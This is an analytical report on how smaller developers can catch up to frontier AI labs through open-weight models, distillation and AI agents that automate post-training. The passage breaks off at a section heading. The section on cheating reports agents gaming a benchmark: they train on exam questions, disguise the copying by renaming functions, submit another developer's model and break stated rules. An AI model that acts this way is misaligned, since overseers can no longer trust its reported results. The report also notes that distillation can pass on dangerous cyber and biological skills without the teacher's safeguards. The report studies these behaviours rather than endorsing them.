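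A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability if the best models are improving quickly. K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Test scores may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Nathan Lambert, who helped to build Olmo 3, wrote in Interconnects that Chinese developers approach benchmarks in a way that makes their models look a bit closer to the frontier than they are. When Moonshot announced K3, it published results on 35 tests, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose the tests, so the results are weak evidence of general ability. Open-weight models are probably even further behind the strongest models in existence, because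 companies don't offer all of their models to the public.

Even a lag of seven months is short compared with waiting for training to become affordable. On the estimates Barnett collected, a group with $1 million would have to wait 1.5 to 5.7 years before it could repeat a $500 million training run.

### What further training can add

Further training can greatly improve a model in one field for a small fraction of what the model originally cost to train. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.7, which Mercor trained further on legal tasks, originally took 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That much compute would cost about $9 million on the assumptions used above for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mercor spent about $500,000, or 5 to 6% as much. DeepSeek's extra training for R1 cost a similar share of what it had spent on the base model.

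Improving a model's general ability is much harder for a small group. The company that released the model has already made the easy improvements, usually with more tasks and more experienced staff. Much of a model's broad knowledge comes from pretraining, as R1's weakness on factual questions suggested. A group could continue pretraining on a large amount of new text, but that would take the chips, data and skills it was trying to do without.

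A group working on general improvements would also be competing with the next free release. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K2.6 twelve weeks later. K2.5 scored 148.4 on Epoch AI's index and K2.6 scored 151.4, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A group that had spent those weeks improving K2.5 would have needed a three-point gain just to match K2.6. It would then have had to adapt its work to the new model, and the Olmo 3 team found that post-training settings don't carry over reliably.

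A small group is therefore limited to roughly the general capability of the models others have released. The group can exceed that level in a narrow field if it has good practice tasks, and some dangerous capabilities are narrow. Such tasks are much easier to get for cybersecurity than for laboratory biology.

### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal all of those probabilities, so the word now usually means training on text the teacher generates.

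Suppose a developer wants its model to solve harder mathematics problems. It collects thousands of problems, has the teacher write out its reasoning and answers, and throws away the wrong solutions. The student then learns to predict the remaining solutions token by token, as it did with text in pretraining. Unlike a single RL score, a worked solution gives the student something to learn from at every token, even on a problem it would never have solved by itself.

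DeepSeek tested this by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on examples from the training of R1. There were about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or roughly 4 billion tokens in total by Epoch AI's calculation. The table shows scores on two mathematics tests, the AIME exam and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
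|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy based on Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Copy based on Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Copy based on Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Copy based on Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest copy did far better than DeepSeek's attempt to train the same 32-billion-parameter model directly with RL, which reached 47% on AIME. It was also cheap to make. Training a model of that size on one pass through 4 billion tokens takes about 530 H100-hours, or $1,600 at $3 an hour.

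Smaller copies' scores dropped much more on some tests than on others. The smallest still solved 84% of the MATH problems, but on GPQA it scored only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing. A developer that looked only at MATH would badly overestimate how much of R1's ability the copy had kept.

A newer method has the student attempt each problem and the teacher correct the attempt. Alibaba reported that this raised a small Qwen 3 model's AIME score to 74.4%, compared with 55.0% from copying finished solutions, and took about a tenth of the compute that RL would have needed. The method is easiest with an open-weight teacher, because the developer can see the teacher's probabilities. Open-weight models are therefore useful as teachers as well as starting points.

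A distiller no longer needs experts to write its worked examples, and it can copy some of the effects of a secret training method without discovering the method. It still needs good questions, chips for training, and a base model, which it can download. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that the questions are often the hardest part today.

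Money is not much of an obstacle. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for Grok 4, 4 billion tokens would cost $60,000. Even 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million, which a small group with a few million dollars could just about afford if the seller allowed the purchase.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's answers without permission, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts it called fraudulent, and said it had traced each campaign with high confidence to a particular developer.

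According to Anthropic, MiniMax carried out more than 13 million of the exchanges and wanted Claude's skill at coding and using tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot carried out more than 3.4 million exchanges, which covered reasoning, coding, data analysis, vision and computer control. DeepSeek carried out just over 150,000. It sought reasoning on many kinds of task, had Claude grade answers for use in RL, and asked for uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions.

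None of the three accused labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google and OpenAI made similar allegations that month, according to Lawfare.

Later allegations were larger. In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed campaigns to seven developers. The table lists the five developers for which Anthropic published totals, and includes daily averages because the totals cover different periods.

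| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

An exchange is not the same as a training example, since Zhipu used much of its traffic to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Zhipu used Claude to write practice tasks and filter data, and that Alibaba used it to help develop RL environments and other software for building models. In those cases the companies used Claude for engineering work as well as for answers to copy.

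Three American security agencies also accused six Chinese companies of model distillation on 8 September. One of them, StepFun, was not among the seven Anthropic named. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

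Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, another of the companies Anthropic named, called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. He told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that the technique is normal but objects to companies using it on Claude secretly and without permission.

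Nobody outside the companies has verified the counts, as SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) points out, but there is independent evidence of the practice. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which showed Chinese organisations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. It is fairly clear that Chinese developers have trained on American models' answers, but much less clear how much they gained.

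### How much copying contributes

Anthropic says that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that view and uses it to argue for chip export controls.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute this saves. The copies of R1 matched models with several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA, and models with hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. This large difference suggests that either test alone is a poor guide, so Epoch AI also looked for broader comparisons. Olmo 3, which trained partly on other models' outputs, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

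None of these comparisons measures compute directly, and Olmo 3 had other improvements too. Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but less than tenfold. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, a threefold to fivefold saving equals about six to eight months of ordinary progress. That is large compared with the current lag of open-weight models.

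Lambert is more cautious and did not consider distillation "a crucial factor" in what the Chinese companies could do. He calculated that MiniMax and Moonshot might have obtained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens by February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. (Epoch AI's figure for MiniMax alone is about 100 billion.) Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion, so Lambert agrees that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. He wrote this before Anthropic published the much larger numbers for the summer.

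Lambert's strongest argument is that a model trained with RL has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute. The teacher's text can give a student a good start in an unfamiliar field, but the developer then has to produce more examples, filter them and do extensive RL. As companies have put more effort into RL, copying has contributed a smaller share of a model's performance. The R1 copies did well without RL of their own, but their teacher had learned to solve exam problems. Long tasks with tools may be harder to learn from examples alone.

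Choosing a teacher is also difficult. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher makes a student worse, and the Olmo 3 team and a similar open project struggled to benefit from the strongest models available. Sometimes a smaller model is a better teacher. In those cases, a follower that lost access to the best American models could use an open-weight teacher instead, so the loss would hurt it less than one might expect.

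Test scores don't settle the disagreement. According to SCSP, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November. Most of the catching up therefore happened before the campaigns Anthropic has counted, although the American agencies say the practice began by late 2024, and earlier copying may have gone unnoticed. SCSP itself says such scores cannot separate a company's own progress from what it copied.

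Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a better test. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic says they leave distillers with 90 to 99% less data. If copying is as important as Anthropic believes, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next few releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days shows no sign of that yet, but Moonshot could have collected its data before the safeguards took effect.

Copying might matter for safety in cybersecurity even if it adds little overall. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI later ranked as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. The timing suggests that this may have helped, but Zhipu also had public data on software vulnerabilities and its own RL. Anthropic also reports from its own experiments that copying a model's general reasoning can help a student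 model acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the copied text has little to do with those subjects. The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic has not published the size of the effect, so it is hard to judge how much this helps someone who could already download a strong model.

### Dependence on the leaders

A model trained on another model's outputs can occasionally surpass it. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had trained Sonnet on Opus's outputs. But Anthropic also had its own chips, tasks and researchers. A group without these can mostly expect to reproduce abilities the original model already has, after a delay to collect the data and train on it.

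Both shortcuts also depend on decisions the borrower doesn't control. Open-weight models improve only if some well-funded developer keeps releasing them, and a distiller needs continued access to a good teacher. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. If the leading developers withheld all their new models and nobody released new weights, small groups would keep the models they had already downloaded, but to make further progress they would have to supply the inputs they had been borrowing.

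## AI agents that do the engineering

A group that loses access to newer models can still use the ones it has downloaded as engineers. AI agents can already find training data, write the code for a training run, start the run and fix it when it crashes. If they do this well enough, a newcomer will need far fewer of the specialists companies now pay millions of dollars a year. The best evidence so far concerns post-training, where a test can score an agent's work automatically.

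### Ten hours with one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of the same name that several other teams now use. In each trial, an AI agent trains one of four small base models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, to do well on one of seven exams. The exams cover school and competition mathematics, programming, science, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing a correct command for a software tool). The agent gets the base model, a script for scoring it, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. It gets no starter code, training data, settings or human help. Its result is the exam score of the trained model it submits.

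The agent may not train on the exam questions, change the scoring software or submit a model that someone else has trained. A language model inspects the code and data from each trial for violations. If it finds one, the agent gets only the score of the untrained base model.

Rank and colleagues published a record of Claude Opus 4.5 trying to improve Google's Gemma 3 4B at HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The agent first tested the base model, which solved none of 20 sample problems. It searched the web for programming examples, wrote a training script and added a filter to remove copies of the test problems. Its first training run, on 203,178 examples, hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a run. It then downloaded a missing file that had been causing the scoring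 software to crash. The model now solved 28.7% of the problems, and a last run on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The trial took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent, plus up to $30 for the chip.

To combine the seven exams, Rank and colleagues weight each one by 1 / (makers' score − base score). The makers' score is what the model's own developer achieved with its post-trained version. A point on the AIME mathematics exam therefore counts about three times as much as a point on function calling, where post-training usually adds far more. With these weights, the base models average 7.5% and the makers' versions 51.1%. The share of the gap that an agent closes, averaged over the seven exams, is

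(agent's score − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5)

An agent that scores 23.2%, for example, has closed 36% of the gap.

### Scores since September 2025

| Model behind the agent | Version of the test | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | Original, March 2026 | 9.9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | Original, March 2026 | 17.1% | 22% |
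| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original, March 2026 | 23.2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1, July 2026 | 27.2% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.1, July 2026 | 33.8% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably 1.1 | 36.2% | 66% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 come from Gao and colleagues. The GPT-5.6 Sol figure comes from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which doesn't specify the version, but its results for several other agents match those for version 1.1.

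Scores from different versions of the test are not strictly comparable. Its designers released version 1.1 to make cheating harder, and by September they had written new rules for a version 1.2. But the changes probably don't explain the rise, because two models' scores barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6% on the original test and 22.0% in the later results, while GPT-5.4 fell from 20.2% to 19.0%. The table omits the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the autumn of 2026, which would probably score higher.

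The first part of the gap is the easiest to close. A base model often gives the right answer in a form that the scoring software rejects. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples before the questions, the base models averaged 18.1% without any training. In ten hours, Opus 4.6 got only five points above that. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought getting near 50% would probably take distillation, RL or new methods. The best agents have now passed 30%, so they have started on the harder part.

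### Narrow wins and cheating

On some individual tests, models improved by AI agents have already outscored the developers' own versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma 3 4B's score on function calling to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version. An agent raised SmolLM3's score on the same test to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version, and another raised Gemma's score on difficult science questions to 33%, compared with 31% for Google's version.

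The makers had thousands of chip-hours, but they wanted a model that could also chat, write code, handle many languages and behave safely. The agent could ignore those goals, and so could a group that wants a model for one harmful purpose. These narrow results may therefore be a better guide than the overall scores to what such a group could do.

Some agents cheated. The inspecting model flagged Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original results, in 12 of its 84 trials. Opus had copied exam problems into the training data, and in one case it had renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's own post-trained version of the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one trial that the rules barred it from generating training data with OpenAI's paid service, then did so about four and a half hours later. Gemini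 3.1 Pro had no violations.

Better models have not solved this problem. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Opus 4.6 for its experiments because Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave erratic results or trained on exam questions.

In a real project, an agent that trains a model on the exam questions produces a high score and little new ability, and somebody has to notice before the developer spends more money on the model. An inexperienced team could keep some test questions on a computer that the agent can't reach. This takes little effort and would catch most copying, but not an agent that studies the kinds of mistakes a model makes on the exam and writes training examples to fix them, as Opus 4.6 did on function calling.

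### Teaching the skill to an open model

AI models can be trained to train other models. In November 2026 Gao and colleagues reported that they had taught this skill to an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. They had stronger models attempt the 281 practice tasks that their software had built from published research, with up to five hours per attempt. They also advised these stronger models on common mistakes, such as training on too few examples or forgetting to teach a model when to stop writing.

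They then discarded every session that contained one of these mistakes, involved cheating or failed to improve the base model. They fine-tuned the Qwen model on the 324 sessions that remained. Its score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8% in the same setting. Before the fine-tuning, it had completed a valid training run in 15 of the 28 trials. Afterwards it did so in all 28 and improved the base model in 26.

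The fine-tuned model scored much higher with both filters than with either one alone. On a shorter version of the test with a different scoring scale, it scored 53% when Gao and colleagues applied both filters, 31% when they removed only the sessions with bad habits, and 26% when they removed only those that brought no improvement.

Collecting the sessions was probably cheap. In a sample of 100, 56 passed the filters, so getting 324 good sessions would take about 580 attempts. If each attempt used one chip for the full five hours, the total would be about 2,900 chip-hours, costing less than $9,000 at $3 an hour, plus fees for the stronger models. Gao and colleagues also had to work out which mistakes to look for, but they have published their list, code and data.

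A newcomer may not need to repeat this, because the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4% in the same setting without such training. In 10 of its 28 trials, it used distillation, in which a larger model writes examples for the small one to copy. The rules allowed this if the agent ran the larger model itself, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never tried it.

These scores are not comparable with the official ones. Gao and colleagues used a weaker chip, but they gave every agent data sets in advance, including ones that successful agents had used in published trials. Choosing the data is an important part of the job, so this saved the agents some of the hardest decisions.

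### Carrying out a plan and changing it

Lim and colleagues examined how agents used their ten hours in 1,338 PostTrainBench trials. They counted it as a change of strategy when an agent switched its training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages between one run and the next. Any other change, such as a new learning rate, counted as an adjustment to the same strategy. Only 74 of the 3,557 pairs of consecutive runs (2.1%) involved a change of strategy.

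The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the problem. Agents in Anthropic's Claude Code usually fine-tuned all of a model's weights, while those in OpenAI's Codex usually trained a small set of added weights. They kept using these methods even on AIME, where the finished models solved almost no problems.

Lim and colleagues then tested whether the agents lacked information. They gave Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of advice taken from open training software, and a second agent that diagnosed problems. With this help, Opus 4.6 closed an average of 75% of the gap on three exams with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, up from 49%. But it adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about details and none of its 21 suggestions for a different strategy. In one trial, Opus 4.6 recorded that fine-tuning had stopped helping and wrote a program for RL, but never ran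 the program.

A person could fix this with one instruction. Lim and colleagues copied a trial at its midpoint and told the agent in the copy to switch to a specific alternative strategy. The copy scored higher than the original on all three exams, by up to 17.4 percentage points, with the same time remaining. Telling the agent only to reconsider its strategy had no effect. The experiment used one trial per exam, and the researchers chose both when to switch and what to switch to, so it shows that a better choice was available but not how often a person would find it.

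On this evidence, agents can replace many of the engineers who carry out a plan, but not the leaders who decide when to abandon it. A newcomer that hires one experienced person and runs many agents might therefore do much better than a newcomer that relies on agents alone.

However, better software around the model can supply some of this judgement. *TrainExplorer* describes a system that starts with a library of more than 300 research papers. One agent must choose several strategies from the library before training begins. Other agents then change one part of the training recipe at a time to see which changes help. The open-weight GLM-5.2 switched strategy in 37.5% of its steps in this system, compared with 9.5% in Claude Code. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, higher than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model.

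Agents are less consistent at RL. *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues, gave them six tasks, some of which required a model to learn by acting in a simulated setting. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household errands, an agent raised a model's success rate from 6% to 93% with fine-tuning followed by the RL algorithm GRPO. On a test of answering questions by searching the web, the gain was under three points, which could be chance. ALFWorld was the only task on which RL using fresh attempts by the model produced the best final model. RL is especially important for training agents, so this weakness matters more than one would infer from the PostTrainBench average.

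### Larger models

Training a model with a few billion parameters leaves out much of what makes frontier work difficult. In *A-Evolve-Training*, a separate project at Amazon, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had agents post-train a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public competition run by Nvidia. Models in the competition had to solve logic puzzles by discovering a hidden rule and applying it.

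The work took several weeks and four rounds. In each round, one agent repeated the standard recipe to show how much scores varied by chance, and seven others each tried a different kind of change. Another agent summarised the results, and one more rewrote the instructions for the next round. The model's score rose from 0.80 to 0.86, which put it eighth among about 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87.

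The agents also changed their approach when a score turned out to be misleading. In the third round, they raised the score on the team's internal test from 0.84 to 0.93, but the competition score barely moved. In the fourth, they looked for changes that improved the competition score even if the internal one fell. Lim and colleagues rarely saw agents revise a plan like this. But people at Amazon had written a permanent rule that the competition score took priority, so the agents did not have to work out which score to trust, and a developer building a new general model has no competition score to use.

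People had also prepared the starting setup, checking the training code, data formats, scoring and cluster settings before the first round. That setup alone scored 0.80. The agents therefore skipped much of the work that beginners fail at.

Shi and colleagues explain why methods that work on small models take more time and compute on large ones. An agent working on a GPT-2-sized model can run an experiment in five minutes, repeat it to rule out chance and try many alternatives. With a 30-billion-parameter model, each repeat is another full training run. The same system has completed post-training runs on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but there were no human results to compare with, so nobody knows whether the output was good.

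All of this evidence is about post-training, and there is much less public evidence about pretraining. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which agents tried to speed up the pretraining of a GPT-2-size model. Even with hints, the best agents achieved only 46% of the improvement that people had made. That result is too old to show much about current agents, and training a model as small as GPT-2 doesn't involve the problems with large clusters that delayed more experienced teams.

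### Inside the leading companies

The leading companies have the most experience using agents on large models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, described AI systems as increasingly integral to research at these companies. Some observers saw this as a sign that full automation was coming.

OpenAI's use of agents grew quickly during 2026. By the company's measure, its agents were still doing less work than its researchers in June. They later did 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These figures measure effort, and an agent's workday may produce less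 than a person's.

Estimates of the benefit vary. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed several in July. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gave self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold, while METR's own work had found gains of about twofold. Both organisations advised a great deal of caution. Anthropic also said that its staff were adding eight times as many lines of code, but METR noted that lines of code are hard to translate into research productivity. Four of 18 people in Anthropic's survey thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

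More productive researchers don't necessarily make a company's models improve faster. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, though that figure doesn't measure how much time the person spent. Todd had similarly judged in the earlier *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

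In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones. His claim is compatible with the October report, since AI can contribute a lot while people still direct most of the work. However, he was describing his own company's products.

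Cotra and colleagues at METR found that OpenAI's pretraining has accelerated since early 2026. The acceleration began months before agents were doing as much work as people at OpenAI, so it fits better with gw's suggestion that the company had fixed an old problem with scaling up. Agents may have helped with the fix or with later gains, but the loss figures alone aren't enough to tell.

### How much of a delay agents could remove

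Suppose a follower would need 12 months to match a leader's model. Engineering takes up 60% of that time, and waiting for experiments and training runs takes up the other 40%. If agents make the engineering five times as fast, the follower needs

12 × (0.4 + 0.6 / 5) = 6.2 months

Of these, 4.8 months are waiting time, so even infinitely fast engineers would need at least that long. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

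| Share of the 12 months spent on engineering | Engineering twice as fast | Five times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9.6 months | 8.2 months | 7.2 months |
| 60% | 8.4 months | 6.2 months | 4.8 months |
| 80% | 7.2 months | 4.3 months | 2.4 months |

Nobody has published good figures for either assumption. The fivefold speed-up is higher than the estimates METR reviewed, which came from people who already knew how to build frontier models. Beginners might gain more because they have more to learn, or less because they would miss more of the agents' mistakes. The lowest figure in the table is unrealistic for a follower that starts from scratch, since Epoch AI estimates that a new training run alone takes about three months.

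The calculation also assumes that engineering and waiting happen one after the other. But engineers often write code while a model trains, so speeding up their work would save less time than calculated.

Agents could also change the waiting time. In the trials by Gao and colleagues, 49% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training runs improved on the best result so far, compared with 19% of GPT-5.4's. DeepSeek's model needed about two runs for each improvement, and GPT-5.4 needed about five. When a run takes weeks, an agent that chooses experiments well could save a follower more time than one that writes code quickly. An agent that keeps suggesting pointless experiments would make the wait longer.

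### Whether leaders or followers gain more

AI agents arguably help followers more than leaders, because the leading companies already employ many of the people who know how to run large projects, while a newcomer may have none. Anyone can now download a model that does much of the routine engineering, and software such as *TrainExplorer* can bring in methods from published research. A state whose scientists are inexperienced, or whose best engineers refuse to work for it, would benefit most.

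This argument assumes that a shortage of engineering skill causes much of the follower's delay. If the main obstacle is chips, faster engineers will mostly be waiting for chips. The argument also assumes that agents can handle the important decisions on a large training run, and the public evidence is weakest on this point.

Leaders may gain more because they have better agents and more compute. Companies use new models internally before selling them, and never offer some of them to the general public. Suppose the agent that makes engineering five times as fast reaches the follower three months late. The follower completes a quarter of the project at the old speed and the rest at the new one, so the project takes 3 + 9 × 0.52, or 7.7 months, instead of 6.2. Leaders can also train their agents on private records of failed runs, which could teach the agents things that no published paper contains.

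Running the agents costs money too. A dozen engineers who each used $600 of computing a day would spend $1.8 million in a year of 250 working days. At $7,000 each a day, they would spend $21 million, far more than a small group has. The leaders can also run many more of the experiments that the agents propose.

However, the leaders' extra resources help only if they speed up progress. DeepMind's October report suggests that a company can automate most of its coding without progressing much faster. If the work has to wait for ideas, large experiments or human approval, thousands of additional agents may achieve little.

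Automation could also shorten a follower's delay while widening the leader's advantage. A follower 12 months behind trails by the progress the leader makes in 12 months. If automation cuts the delay to 6.2 months but doubles the leader's pace, the follower trails by 12.4 months of progress at the old pace. With that shorter delay, the gap in ability grows whenever the leader's pace increases by a factor of more than 12 / 6.2, or about 1.9. The follower would still reach any particular dangerous capability 6.2 months after the leader instead of 12.

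There is little evidence that could settle how much followers gain from agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing data comes from benchmarks, which may not reflect how far companies have automated their work. A more direct test would give several inexperienced teams the same chips and ask them to reproduce an older open model. Some teams would have agents, some an experienced leader, and some both. If the teams with only agents did as well as those with a leader, agents would have removed the need for experienced leaders for models at that level. A government could afford a handful of attempts at a model like Olmo 3, and a trial with smaller models would cost much less.

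The most useful experiment for the leaders would be to double the number of agents on some research projects while keeping the compute for experiments fixed. If those projects advanced much faster than similar ones, the leaders' larger supply of agents would be an advantage. If they hardly sped up, the leaders' advantage would depend mainly on their chips.

Public test scores are weaker evidence of whether automation is helping followers catch up or leaders pull away. If followers are gaining, open-weight models should take less time to match each level the leaders reach. If leaders are pulling away, the gap in scores at any one time should grow on a test without a ceiling. Both could happen together, and distillation would also shorten the delay, so interpreting the scores would require records of how each developer did the work.

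## What the record of newcomers shows

Several organisations have tried to catch up with the leading developers with plenty of some inputs and little of others. Meta and xAI had money and chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax had strong researchers but much less compute. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence had famous founders whom investors were eager to fund. None of these cases isolates the effect of a single input, since xAI also hired good researchers and the Chinese companies had thousands of chips, but together they show which shortages delayed a developer and for how long.

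The last column below gives the time since a leading model first reached the same level. The comparisons use different tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Developer | Started | Compute for one large model (operations) | Date of comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | New laboratory in mid-2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | September 2026 | About 3 |
| xAI | July 2023 | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | September 2026 | 2 to 3 |
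| DeepSeek | 2023 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ (V4 Pro) | April 2026 | 8 |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Unclear | December 2026 | 3 |
| Zhipu | 2019 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ (GLM-4) | June 2026 | 6 |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Unclear | April 2026 | Unclear |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ (Inkling) | July 2026 | More than 3 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Unclear | December 2026 | No known release |
| Allen Institute for AI | Before 2020 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ (Olmo 3) | December 2025 | 15 in mathematics, more in science |

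### Meta's lost year

In July 2024 Meta was close to the frontier. By Epoch AI's estimates, Llama 3.1 405B took as much compute to train as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meta also had plenty of data and several years' experience of large training runs. But its next models, released as Llama 4 in April 2025, were disappointing. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that they scored 18 and 13 on a general index of ability. Fortune (2026) reports that critics accused Meta of training on test questions, which a former executive denied. Meta had also been training a much larger version, Behemoth, but reportedly discussed abandoning it.

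Meta then set up a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, was released in April 2026 and scored 52 on the same index, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Much of the jump from 18 to 52 probably came from reasoning, which the Llama 4 models did not do. DeepSeek had explained how to train a reasoning model three months before Llama 4 came out, but Meta took another year to release a frontier-class reasoning model. *Life After Llama* notes that this model, Muse Spark, was still weak at coding and agent work. Those are the skills for which developers need the most RL environments.

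Meta improved quickly after that. On a later version of the index, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 53 in July, version 1.2 scored 57 in August and version 1.3 scored 61 in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Version 1.3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 66. Its largest single gain was on a test of agents doing banking tasks, so its overall score may exaggerate how much the model improved in general.

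The tie with OpenAI didn't last long. By 16 September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a different index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Meta therefore took about 17 months after Llama 4, and about 14 after setting up the new laboratory, to get within three months of the leader. Neither a lack of chips nor inexperience with pretraining can explain the delay. Meta called Muse "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts", in a statement quoted by Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). That suggests problems throughout the training recipe and the organisation. But Meta changed its leaders, researchers and methods at about the same time, so outsiders can't tell which change mattered most.

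### What xAI's compute bought

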